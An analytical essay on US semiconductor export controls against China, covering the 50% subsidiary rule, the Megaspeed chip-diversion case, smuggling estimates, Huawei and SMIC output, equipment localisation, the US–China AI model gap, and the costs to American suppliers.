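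A designated firm could respond by cutting its stake to 49%. The rule treats a large minority holding or shared board members as a warning sign that the exporter should investigate, but doesn't automatically require a licence in either case.

Under the rule, exporters can be liable even if they didn't know who owned a customer. If they don't know how much of a company a designated firm owns, they must find out, apply for a licence or use an exemption before they ship. Some would probably refuse to sell to Chinese companies with complicated ownership. The rule could therefore reduce supplies to firms it doesn't cover, much as the vague 2007 rule did.

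Nobody has been able to measure any of this, because the rule was in force for only about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it in November 2025, and a temporary licence covered some transactions throughout that time. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. BIS says it will consider public comments in later rulemaking, so the rule may return in a different form.

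If it returns, companies just above and just below the 50% line would make a useful comparison. A company 52% owned by designated firms should be similar to one 47% owned by them, except that only the first would need a licence. Researchers would have to use ownership data from before September 2025, because designated firms have since had plenty of time to sell enough shares to fall below the line.

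Companies unrelated to a restricted firm can also act as intermediaries. Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, was already on the Entity List when BIS designated four other Chinese companies for supplying it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*, the four companies provided Intel and Nvidia hardware, Microsoft software, and manufacturing. These are BIS's reasons for the designations, not a court's findings. If they are right, Sugon kept getting American parts for some time after American companies had to stop selling to it, and its supplier records would have shown only Chinese names. Some of the Chinese suppliers that restricted firms add may therefore be reselling American goods.

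### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's AI chips, is the best-known case of suspected diversion, the unlicensed transfer of controlled goods to a buyer who isn't allowed to have them. Renting out such chips abroad to Chinese customers was generally legal at the time, but sending them to China required a licence, so the case depends on where the chips went after Megaspeed got them.

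Officials have confirmed the investigation but haven't published its results. In a joint statement on 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

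BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026) counts three in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand, and reports that licence applications for all seven face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the legal grounds as a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. BIS did not say that any diversion had taken place, or which chips it was worried about.

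One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights.

In March, prosecutors charged three men over servers worth about $2.5 billion, and on 8 December the Department of Justice announced an expanded indictment in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). According to Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer had a broker use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, and send them to Megaspeed. They also accuse a Chinese electronics executive who allegedly worked for Megaspeed of paying for servers and helping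 to arrange their shipment to China.

The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and another man charged in March signed a plea agreement in September. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed's former chief executive. No court has yet decided whether Megaspeed's chips went to China.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with the American inspections and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count of serial numbers, checked against Nvidia's sales records, would be useful evidence if outsiders could verify it. But it would not show whether chips missing from the data centres had gone to a lawful buyer, or whether those present today had been elsewhere last year.

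Reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that chips were diverted to China also need care. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026) attributes the admission to Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman describing a closed interview. In a written statement, Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. The two accounts can both be true, since other buyers may have diverted Nvidia chips. Nvidia's defence is that it didn't know. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator wants to see the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company.

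### How many chips get through?

The Justice Department says it has charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling worth billions of dollars. These cases are a starting point for estimating how many chips are smuggled, but that requires converting dollar values into chips. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 67,000 chips if an eight-chip server costs $300,000, or 40,000 if it costs $500,000.

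Researchers then have to guess how much smuggling investigators never find:

total diverted = chips in known cases ÷ share of smuggling that investigators discover

There is no good way to measure what share of chip smuggling investigators discover, so the total is hard to estimate from known cases. If those cases involve 50,000 chips, the total could be 100,000 (if investigators discover half of all smuggling) or 500,000 (if they discover a tenth). A rise in prosecutions doesn't help much, because it could mean more smuggling or more investigators.

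Another approach is to subtract the chips found in a region from the chips sold there, but a small error in the count can cause a large error in the estimate of how many are missing. Suppose distributors sell a million AI chips to Southeast Asian customers and researchers find 900,000 in the region's data centres. That leaves 100,000 that may have gone to China. If the data centre count could be wrong by 10% in either direction, the number missing could be anywhere from 10,000 to 190,000.

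The same problem affects estimates that start in China. Researchers can add up the computing that Chinese companies seem to use, then subtract their lawful purchases, Chinese-made chips and computing rented abroad. The remainder may come from smuggled chips, but it also includes the errors in all the other figures, several of which companies have reasons to hide.

Published estimates of chip smuggling span wide ranges. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggling would hardly matter to China's supply at the low end of that range, but it would be one of the country's main sources of advanced chips at the high end.

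Black-market prices might be more informative than the number of chips. Suppose a server costs $300,000 in America and a Shenzhen dealer sells a smuggled one for $450,000. A Chinese company with $9 million can get around the control, but it can buy only 20 servers instead of 30, with no manufacturer's warranty or repairs. The control has still cut what the company can buy by a third. If the price difference later disappeared, smuggling might have become easier, or buyers might have found Chinese chips or licensed H200s that were good enough.

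## Have the controls slowed China's chip and AI industries as a whole?

Export controls have probably reduced China's output of advanced AI chips and the total computing power it has for AI. They have probably also helped Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment by pushing local customers towards them. Nobody has measured either effect well. The small gap between the best American and Chinese AI models doesn't show how much the controls have slowed China, because it could exist whether they had a large effect or none.

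### Why firm studies don't add up to a national effect

Comparisons of designated firms with other Chinese firms count orders that pass to rivals as losses, and miss the damage that item controls do to both groups. An invented industry shows how far off the national picture can be, with output in millions of chips a year:

| | Designated firms | Other firms | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 40 | 60 | 100 |
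| Item controls cut everyone's output by a fifth | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Designation also moves orders for 8 million chips to rivals | 24 | 56 | 80 |

The designated firms end up producing 40% less than they would have without the controls, and the others about 7% less, so comparing the two groups would suggest that designation cut firms' output by about 36%. But the country's total output ends up 20% lower, entirely because of the item controls.

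The designated firms that economists can study may also be too small to matter much nationally. The combined yearly revenue of the 149 firms in the MITRE study was only about 12% of Huawei's revenue in 2020.

### Advanced chips, and how many of them work

Measuring national output of advanced chips avoids these problems, provided that researchers adjust for the chips' speed. In *Will Huawei Catch Up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much slower, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million. By this estimate, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch's range.

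About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which moves data in and out fast enough to keep the processor busy. Epoch expects 510,000 of the 1.5 million to use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and only 240,000 to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The other 750,000 would use a slower kind. The stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

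Estimates of Chinese output can differ by about a factor of four. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites the US commerce secretary's testimony that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch estimates 800,000 for that year, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 805,000. Huawei is also only part of the industry. Chinese companies together delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

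Manufacturing yield is the share of chips that work. It captures how well a factory uses its machines, and it falls quickly as chips get larger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

In Epoch's example, if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips working. Huawei's 2025 AI chip had two main pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 chip has two of about 400. At the defect density in Epoch's example, the smaller size would raise the share of pieces that work from about 18% to 35%.

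There is no reliable public figure for yield in 2026. SemiAnalysis describes yields at SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, as poor, especially for large chips. A subsidised factory with spare machines can make up for a low yield by processing more silicon, so yield is a better guide to what the chips cost than to how many China gets.

### Equipment and computing power

The domestic share of equipment purchases shows how far Chinese chipmakers have replaced foreign machines. The China Semiconductor Industry Association puts this share at 35% in 2025, up from 25% in 2024, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) attributes a similar figure to Deloitte China. But Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives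 23.2% for 2025, up from 8% in 2021.

World market share shows whether Chinese equipment makers are growing faster than their foreign rivals. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) reports that the leading Chinese companies' share rose from 1.2% in 2021 to 5.6% in 2024 and 6.5% in 2025.

That makes the 35% look too high. The industry association SEMI reports that China spent $49.3 billion on chip equipment in 2025, about 37% of the world total of $135 billion. If Chinese companies had made 35% of those sales, they would have had about 13% of the world market, twice the reported 6.5%. A 6.5% world share implies a domestic share of at most about 18%, and less if Chinese companies exported any equipment. Definitions may explain some of the difference, since the 6.5% covers only machines that process wafers and may leave out smaller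 companies. Whichever figure is right, the domestic share has risen a lot since 2021.

The domestic share can also rise while China adds fewer machines overall. If chipmakers used to buy 100 machines a year, 20 of them Chinese, and now buy 60, 30 of them Chinese, the domestic share has risen from 20% to 50% while total purchases have fallen 40%. China's total equipment spending stayed near its record in 2025, so this hasn't happened to equipment as a whole, but it may have happened to the most advanced types. Yole reports that Chinese suppliers are gaining quickly in etching and deposition, which carve and add layers on a chip, but that lithography remains a long-term problem.

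Total AI computing capacity shows what a country's companies can use, whether the chips are domestic, imported or smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. This estimate excludes smuggled chips.

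Smuggling makes even China's total computing power uncertain. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of the total. That implies a total of roughly 2 million, but the uncertainty about smuggling alone means it could be anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out, H100-equivalents also don't account for memory and software, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

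China's share of the world's new AI computing capacity can fall even while its own capacity grows. According to Epoch AI, the world's new capacity doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold in a year. If China's additions only doubled in a year, its share of new capacity would fall from 10% to 8%.

### The case that China would have grown faster

AI Frontiers makes this argument about SMIC. SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine from ASML in 2019 if Washington hadn't persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale. SMIC would probably have bought many more, and Beijing would have paid for much of the expansion. The company might then have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC in Taiwan. Western companies would have invested less because they would have expected Chinese competition to push down their profits.

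The first step is well documented, and the technology gap appears where expected. Epoch puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. The later steps are guesses. Intel and Samsung could both buy EUV machines and still struggled to keep up with TSMC, so SMIC might have struggled too. AI Frontiers gives no range for how many chips SMIC would have made.

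Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines the equipment makers in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. He argues that selling freely to China does not keep it dependent. The United States did not control exports of equipment for making silicon solar cells, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. Tesla began a major push to manufacture in China in 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers. More than 95% of the parts in its Shanghai factory now come from China, and the same supply chain serves Tesla's Chinese competitors.

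Foreign chip equipment companies gave their customers similar help. Before October 2022, they could train Chinese engineers, help plan factories and fix production problems. Industry sources told CSIS that some did contract research on advanced manufacturing processes. The 2022 controls stopped much of that help for advanced chips, and Chinese equipment makers lost legal access to American parts.

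The comparison shows that China can replace foreign suppliers even when there are no export controls. It doesn't show that controls would have stopped China in solar cells and cars, and Allen doesn't claim that it does. He thinks the outcomes differed mainly because chip equipment is far more complex. Solar cells and cars are also two of China's greatest successes. Chinese chip equipment makers stayed tiny before 2019, when Chinese chipmakers could freely buy most foreign machines for older chips.

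### The case that the controls created a protected market

A chipmaker takes a risk when it buys an unproven machine, because one faulty step can ruin a whole batch of chips. If foreign machines are available, few managers want to be the first customer for a Chinese one. The Chinese supplier then earns little revenue and, just as important, learns little about how its machine performs in a real factory. An export control can break this cycle by making foreign machines unavailable, or by making chipmakers fear that they soon will be.

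CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls gave companies their own reason to buy Chinese equipment, as Beijing had long pressed them to do. Before the controls, Chinese equipment had only 10% to 15% of the market. Beijing also reportedly requires chipmakers that want approval to expand to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese companies, according to van Gerven (2026) in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*.

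AI chips show a similar shift. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that Chinese suppliers' share of the home market rose from under 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. A TrendForce projection cited by CSIS puts it at 50% in 2026. But US controls are not the only policy protecting these suppliers from foreign competition, since Beijing has also told companies not to buy Nvidia's H200 unless they have to.

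James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, points to older cases outside the chip industry. He argues that American limits on satellite parts led Europe to develop its own suppliers, and that Turkey built a drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones. He predicts that controls will strengthen China's chip industry in the same way. He chose these cases because the controls went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often that happens. He also mentions a few controls that succeeded, such as those on designs for military jet engine parts, and these protected know-how as well as products.

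Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy. Each control helps Chinese companies that make competing products and hurts those that use the restricted product. Restricting Nvidia's chips helps Huawei's chip business but hurts Chinese AI companies. Restricting lithography machines helps Chinese companies that are trying to build them, but hurts SMIC and, in turn, Huawei, whose chips SMIC makes.

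Even if the protected-market argument holds for China's chip industry, the country as a whole can therefore end up with less computing power. Suppose that without controls China would have bought 4 million H100-equivalents from abroad and made 500,000. With controls, it buys 1.5 million and makes 1 million. Its chip industry is twice as large as it would have been, but its companies have 2.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.5 million.

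### What the timing can tell

China's plans to replace foreign chip technology are much older than the controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency. The equipment targets in a 2015 roadmap included having Chinese suppliers provide half of the machines for making 90 to 32 nanometre chips by 2020, and producing EUV machines in China by 2030. Allen also finds that research spending at eight large Chinese equipment makers grew very fast before 2022 and somewhat more slowly afterwards.

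The controls may have made China's plan achievable. If the domestic share of all equipment was only 8% in 2021, as Yole estimates, chipmakers were still buying little Chinese equipment six years into the roadmap. The faster rise since then supports the protected-market argument, but it doesn't show that China has met its plan. Several reports compare the 35% share for 2025 with a target of 30%, but the roadmap's 30% applied to equipment for 20-to-14-nanometre chips, which are more advanced than most chips made with Chinese machines.

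The start of the effect is also hard to date. Fear of controls began with the American ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, although no significant American controls applied to it yet. More than 800 people worked on this full time. A study that treats October 2022 as the start would count the results of that work as part of the trend before the controls and underestimate how much the controls contributed.

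New machines take years to design and test, so many of the Chinese ones sold in 2023 must have been under development before October 2022. Early signs of damage need the same caution. CSIS notes that China's total chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, following the controls, but most of that drop must have had other causes, because the main rules only came in October. If output had been normal for the first nine months, it would have had to fall by 39% in the last quarter to produce that annual drop.

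Stockpiling distorts the more recent figures. Allen reports that Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy foreign equipment before the rules tightened, and that in 2024 ASML's chief executive expected their buying to slow while they absorbed it. That slowdown would by itself raise the domestic share later. SEMI's spending figures and the Chinese association's shares imply that purchases of Chinese equipment rose from about $12.4 billion in 2024 to $17.3 billion in 2025, while purchases of foreign equipment fell by $5 billion. If $3 billion of the foreign machines bought in 2024 were early purchases for 2025, counting them in 2025 instead would mean the domestic share rose from about 27% to 33%, or 6 points instead of 10.

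The harm to chip output may take even longer to appear. Lithography machines bought before the restrictions can run for many years, and the stockpile of foreign memory has supported Huawei's production through 2026. Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 should be a better test of the memory controls than any evidence so far.

### Why a small gap between AI models proves little

The gap between models is the time since the best American models could first do what the best Chinese ones can do now. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

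Whether China's AI industry appears to lag depends on the test. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a web-design coding comparison, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse in hacking tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of exploiting browser flaws, it gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20.

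The estimated lag also depends on how it is calculated, because companies release models at irregular intervals, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models score 100 in January and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind if compared with the January model and three months behind if compared with the July model. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 110 in April, which gives a lag of six months.

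Even a perfectly measured gap wouldn't show what the controls did. If computing power were all that mattered, the gap would be:

gap in years = log(American computing ÷ Chinese computing) ÷ log(yearly growth in American computing)

Suppose American companies use four times as much computing to train their best models each year, and controls leave a Chinese company with a quarter of what they have. It should be a year behind. If it finds a training method that needs half the computing, the gap falls to six months. If it also doubles its computing with stockpiled chips or chips rented abroad, the gap disappears. The controls would still have held it back a great deal, since without them it could have used the same method and money to move ahead.

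Chinese companies have done all of these things. AI Frontiers reports that China legally imported about a million of Nvidia's slower chips in 2024 alone. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to use computing more efficiently. Companies that have had to rely on Chinese chips have sometimes had obvious problems. According to Epoch, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia.

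Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can narrow the gap further. A company can collect an American model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, which takes much less computing than developing the same abilities independently. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Distillation requires a better model to copy, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that the company could take the lead.

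A gap doesn't prove that the controls worked, either. Chinese companies might trail by seven months because they have less money or started later. Epoch's series begins in 2023, after the main controls, so it doesn't show whether the gap was smaller before them.

A chip shortage might be easier to see in how many people can use a model than in how good the model is. DeepSeek restricted access to its service for developers in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. But AI Frontiers also cites reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle, many of them in badly run data centres. China could have many unused chips and still lack good ones where they are needed.

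### What a sound national counterfactual would need

No country without the controls has a chip industry, government and market similar to China's, so researchers have no good country to compare it with. They could instead compare controlled and uncontrolled types of equipment within China, but they would have to match types that are similarly hard to make. Allen cites an analysis by the brokerage Bernstein in which the complexity of each part of the chip industry predicted China's progress better than the controls did. Even with matching, the controls would affect both groups, because Chinese chipmakers that couldn't expand in advanced chips invested in older ones and so bought more of the uncontrolled machines.

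The alternative is to model the missing production step by step:

chips per year = machines × wafers per machine × chips per wafer × yield

For SMIC, this would mean estimating how many EUV machines it would have bought, how soon its engineers could have used them well, and whether Chinese memory makers could have kept up. Each estimate needs a range. If yield alone could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%, the highest estimate of output is more than twice the lowest. The model should also reproduce China's actual growth in older chips, where Chinese companies could buy most of the machines they wanted. If it predicts far more growth there than China achieved, it will probably overestimate what SMIC lost.

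Researchers would also have to state which controls they are removing and how Beijing and rival chipmakers would have responded. Removing only the 2022 rules leaves the EUV ban in place, along with the fear that began with ZTE. If researchers remove every control since 2018, they have to guess how much Beijing would have spent on chips without that fear, and how much TSMC, Samsung and Intel would have invested if SMIC had been a stronger competitor.

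The effect of the controls should be estimated over time rather than for a single year, because it could reverse. If losing access to foreign chipmaking machines holds back chip production this decade while a protected market builds up Chinese equipment makers, China could have less computing power in 2028 than it would have had without the controls, and more in 2038.

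## What do the controls cost the firms that may no longer sell?

American companies lose sales and cut jobs when BIS restricts one of their Chinese customers. Over the next three years, their revenue is about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. The best-known estimate of the cost, a $130 billion fall in the companies' share values, is much less certain, partly because the shares later recovered. Evidence on whether the controls reduce American research is mixed, and the boom in AI chips would have hidden much of the damage.

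### Lost customers, sales and jobs

The New York Fed study by Crosignani and colleagues compares American suppliers of restricted Chinese firms with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. The figures below are calculated from its results.

| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of customers | −13% | −24% to 0% |
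| American customers | −9% | −23% to +7% |
| Revenue | −8% | −14% to −3% |
| Employees | −7% | −12% to −1% |
| Operating profit, as a share of assets | −25% | −50% to 0% |
| Investment in buildings and equipment, as a share of assets | +14% | −2% to +29% |
| Term loans from large banks | −47% | −67% to −13% |

In the study itself, revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%. The median affected supplier had revenue of about $1.4 billion and 5,000 employees, so it would lose roughly $115 million in annual revenue and 330 jobs.

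Investment didn't fall, which the economists take as a sign that the companies' long-term prospects had not changed much. But banks charged these companies higher interest rates and lent to them for shorter periods. Rates would probably not have risen if the companies had simply wanted to borrow less, so the banks seem to have become more cautious. The loan figures cover only 71 affected borrowers.

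Affected suppliers lost both restricted and unrestricted Chinese customers and didn't replace them. Within three years, they had no significant increase in customers in the United States, Europe or allied Asian countries. American customers became a larger share of the total only because the total shrank.

Lost Chinese customers don't seem to account for the whole decline. The average affected supplier had 62 customers, about six of them Chinese. A 13% fall means losing about eight customers, and the fall in the Chinese share suggests that only about two of those were Chinese. Some of the others may have left because they worried that Washington would restrict them next. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* raises this possibility about firms in third countries. But the affected suppliers may also have been losing customers for reasons unrelated to the controls, in which case the study's estimate of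 the controls' effect is too high.

The estimate could also be too high because some of the orders that affected suppliers turned down may have gone to the comparison firms.

The economists' choice of cases adds a smaller bias. BIS sometimes restricts a Chinese company in stages, adding more subsidiaries each time. In these cases, the economists kept an American supplier in the yearly comparisons only if its shares had reacted worse to the first announcement than to any later one. They did this to leave out announcements that hardly mattered to the supplier, which removed 17 of 156 cases. But a supplier whose shares fell in the month of the first announcement because of a poor sales forecast would be more likely to stay in, and its later fall in revenue would count as an effect of the control. If the 17 had lost no revenue, the average loss would be about 7% instead of 8%. Crosignani and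 colleagues report similar but noisier results with every case included.

### From a 2.5% fall to $130 billion

From the day of the announcement to 20 trading days later, affected suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% beyond what a standard model predicted. Crosignani and colleagues calculate that the average supplier lost $857 million, which implies an average company value of about $34.3 billion. They then multiply by the number of suppliers:

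2.5% × $34.3 billion × 156 = $134 billion, which they round to $130 billion

The fall in share prices is fairly well supported. Liu, Ruan and Zheng find a similar fall of 2.93% for 160 American suppliers of designated firms. Under one of the two models in the New York Fed study, the shares had already fallen 1.1% in the ten days before the announcement. At that rate, they would have lost about 2.3% over the following 21 days anyway. But most of the fall came within a few days of the announcement, which a slow decline wouldn't explain.

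The dollar total is much less certain because share-price reactions varied widely. In a quarter of cases, the shares gained at least 2.4%. That spread gives a margin of error running from roughly $65 billion to $200 billion. The true margin is wider, because a single announcement about a company like Huawei moves many suppliers' shares at once.

Multiplying an average percentage loss by an average company value can also misstate the total loss when companies differ greatly in size. If a $100 billion company loses 1% and a $1 billion company loses 4%, their average loss is 2.5% and their average value is $50.5 billion. Multiplying these averages and doubling the result for the two companies gives a total loss of about $2.5 billion, but the actual total is $1.04 billion. The affected suppliers also vary widely in size, with average assets of $15 billion and median assets of only $1.9 billion.

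The economists also make the total smaller by counting each supplier once. The 2.5% is an average over 250 announcements, which outnumber the suppliers because some had several customers restricted or the same customer restricted more than once. If every announcement cost $857 million, the total would be $214 billion.

The 2.5% and the $130 billion pool announcements from 2010 to 2022, in every industry, about named Chinese customers, so neither is the cost of the October 2022 chip controls. People sometimes use them that way, and *Collateral Damage* attributes both to the announcement of 7 October 2022. The October rules controlled items rather than named customers, so they also affected companies that the study would not count.

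Much less is known about what those rules cost. *Collateral Damage* reports that an index of 30 large chip companies fell by 8% after the October announcement and later recovered, but that figure includes any movement in the wider market. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's research centre, compares monthly exports with the dates of American controls on specific products. American chip exports fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. Foreign rivals probably took some American orders, but some of the gain may have gone to American equipment makers, which also have factories in Singapore.

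### The share prices recovered

Mutual funds help to explain why the shares fell and what the fall means. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli (2025) study 5,275 American funds that invest mainly in US shares. They cite a later version of the New York Fed study, which found a larger initial fall of 3.6% in affected suppliers' shares. At the same average company value, that would raise the estimated loss from $130 billion to about $190 billion.

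Actively managed funds began selling shares in the affected suppliers in the month of the announcement, though they usually kept part of their holding. Within three months they were also selling shares in other American exporters to China that faced no restrictions. Index funds did not sell. An actively managed fund with an extra 2.5% of its money in affected shares earned 0.09 to 0.22 percentage points less than similar funds in the month of the announcement. A 3.6% fall in those shares would produce the lower figure by itself.

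A September 2026 revision of *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* adds that the suppliers' share prices later recovered. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli offer two explanations, which have different implications for the $130 billion.

One explanation for the rebound is that the selling pressure faded. Fund managers may have sold because they didn't want clients to see the shares in their next report. That would have pushed prices below what the companies' future profits justified, until other investors bought the shares and prices recovered. Much of the $130 billion loss in market value would then have been temporary. Investors who sold at the bottom would have lost that part to the buyers, while those who kept their shares would have recovered it.

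The other is that investors came to see the companies as riskier and wanted a higher return for owning them. If a company is expected to earn $10 a share every year, investors who want an 8% annual return will pay $125 a share, while those who want 8.2% will pay $122, which is 2.4% less for the same expected profit. Existing shareholders are poorer in this case, and the company finds it more expensive to raise money. But at an extra 0.2 points a year, the higher return would take about 12 years to make up the fall. A recovery within months would suggest instead that selling pressure had faded or that investors had become less worried.

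The recovery makes $130 billion a poor measure of the profits American companies lost, but it doesn't prove that the controls cost shareholders nothing, because unrelated good news could also have lifted the shares. For example, a control may permanently take 2.5% off a share price, and a surge in demand for the company's chips may then add 5%.

The accounts also suggest that investors expected much of the damage to be temporary. If they had expected the 25% fall in operating profit to be permanent, share prices should have fallen by about 25% too, but they fell by 2.5%. For a company worth 20 times its yearly profit, a 2.5% fall equals half a year's profit, the same amount it would lose if profit fell by 25% for two years. The profit estimate is only weakly significant, though, so the true fall may have been much smaller.

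### A forecast of lost research

*Collateral Damage* warns of a possible "death spiral", in which lower sales leave chip companies with less money for research, their products become less competitive, and sales fall further. In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated the size of the first step. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* asks what would happen if American chip companies lost the entire Chinese market:

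lost research = China's chip purchases × American share × research spending as a share of revenue

lost research = $151.3 billion × 50.7% × 17.7% = $13.6 billion a year

That would be 24% of the industry's research spending in 2024. The model also predicts more than 80,000 lost jobs at chip companies. In a milder scenario meant to represent the Entity List, American companies lose 10% of their Chinese sales and spend $1.4 billion less on research.

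These are forecasts under assumed losses. ITIF says that the full loss is hypothetical and that actual controls are much narrower. Even the 10% is an assumption rather than an estimate of what designations have cost. The model sets research spending as a fixed share of revenue, so research falls in proportion to sales by assumption, and the result can't be evidence that lower sales reduce research.

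ITIF considers it cautious to assume that research stays a fixed share of revenue, because companies generally cut research by more than their revenue falls. The New York Fed study doesn't measure research spending, so it allows only a partial check. It found that employment fell almost in proportion to revenue, as ITIF's model assumes research does, but investment in buildings and equipment didn't fall at all. Research spending could follow employment, because much of it goes on salaries, or investment, because the benefits take years to arrive.

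The model also assumes that American companies find no other buyers. If they replaced half of the lost sales, the loss of research spending would also halve, to $6.8 billion. But ITIF may understate how much Chinese rivals would gain, because it divides the lost sales according to each country's present share of the world market, which gives Chinese companies only $9.1 billion of the $77 billion. Beijing would presumably want them to get far more, and they could spend some of the extra revenue on their own research.

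### What chip companies did

In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024), Andreas Schumacher looks at actual research spending by the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which includes American and allied firms. He used their statements to investors to decide which ones the controls had affected, then compared research spending in the two years before each control with the two years after.

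| Change over two years | Affected companies | Other chip companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after Huawei's 2019 designation | about +30% | about +30% |
| Patent applications after Huawei's 2019 designation | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

Patent applications after October 2022 were not yet public. Schumacher also read the companies' earnings calls with investors and found none in which executives said the controls had reduced innovation. This is weak evidence, since executives have good reason to sound confident to investors.

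Schumacher finds no substantial evidence of harm. That describes the figures fairly, but they would look much the same if the controls had done moderate harm. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 rules and set off a rush to buy AI chips. Most of the affected companies sold such chips or the machines for making them, so they gained most from the rush. Schumacher gives this as a likely reason for their faster growth.

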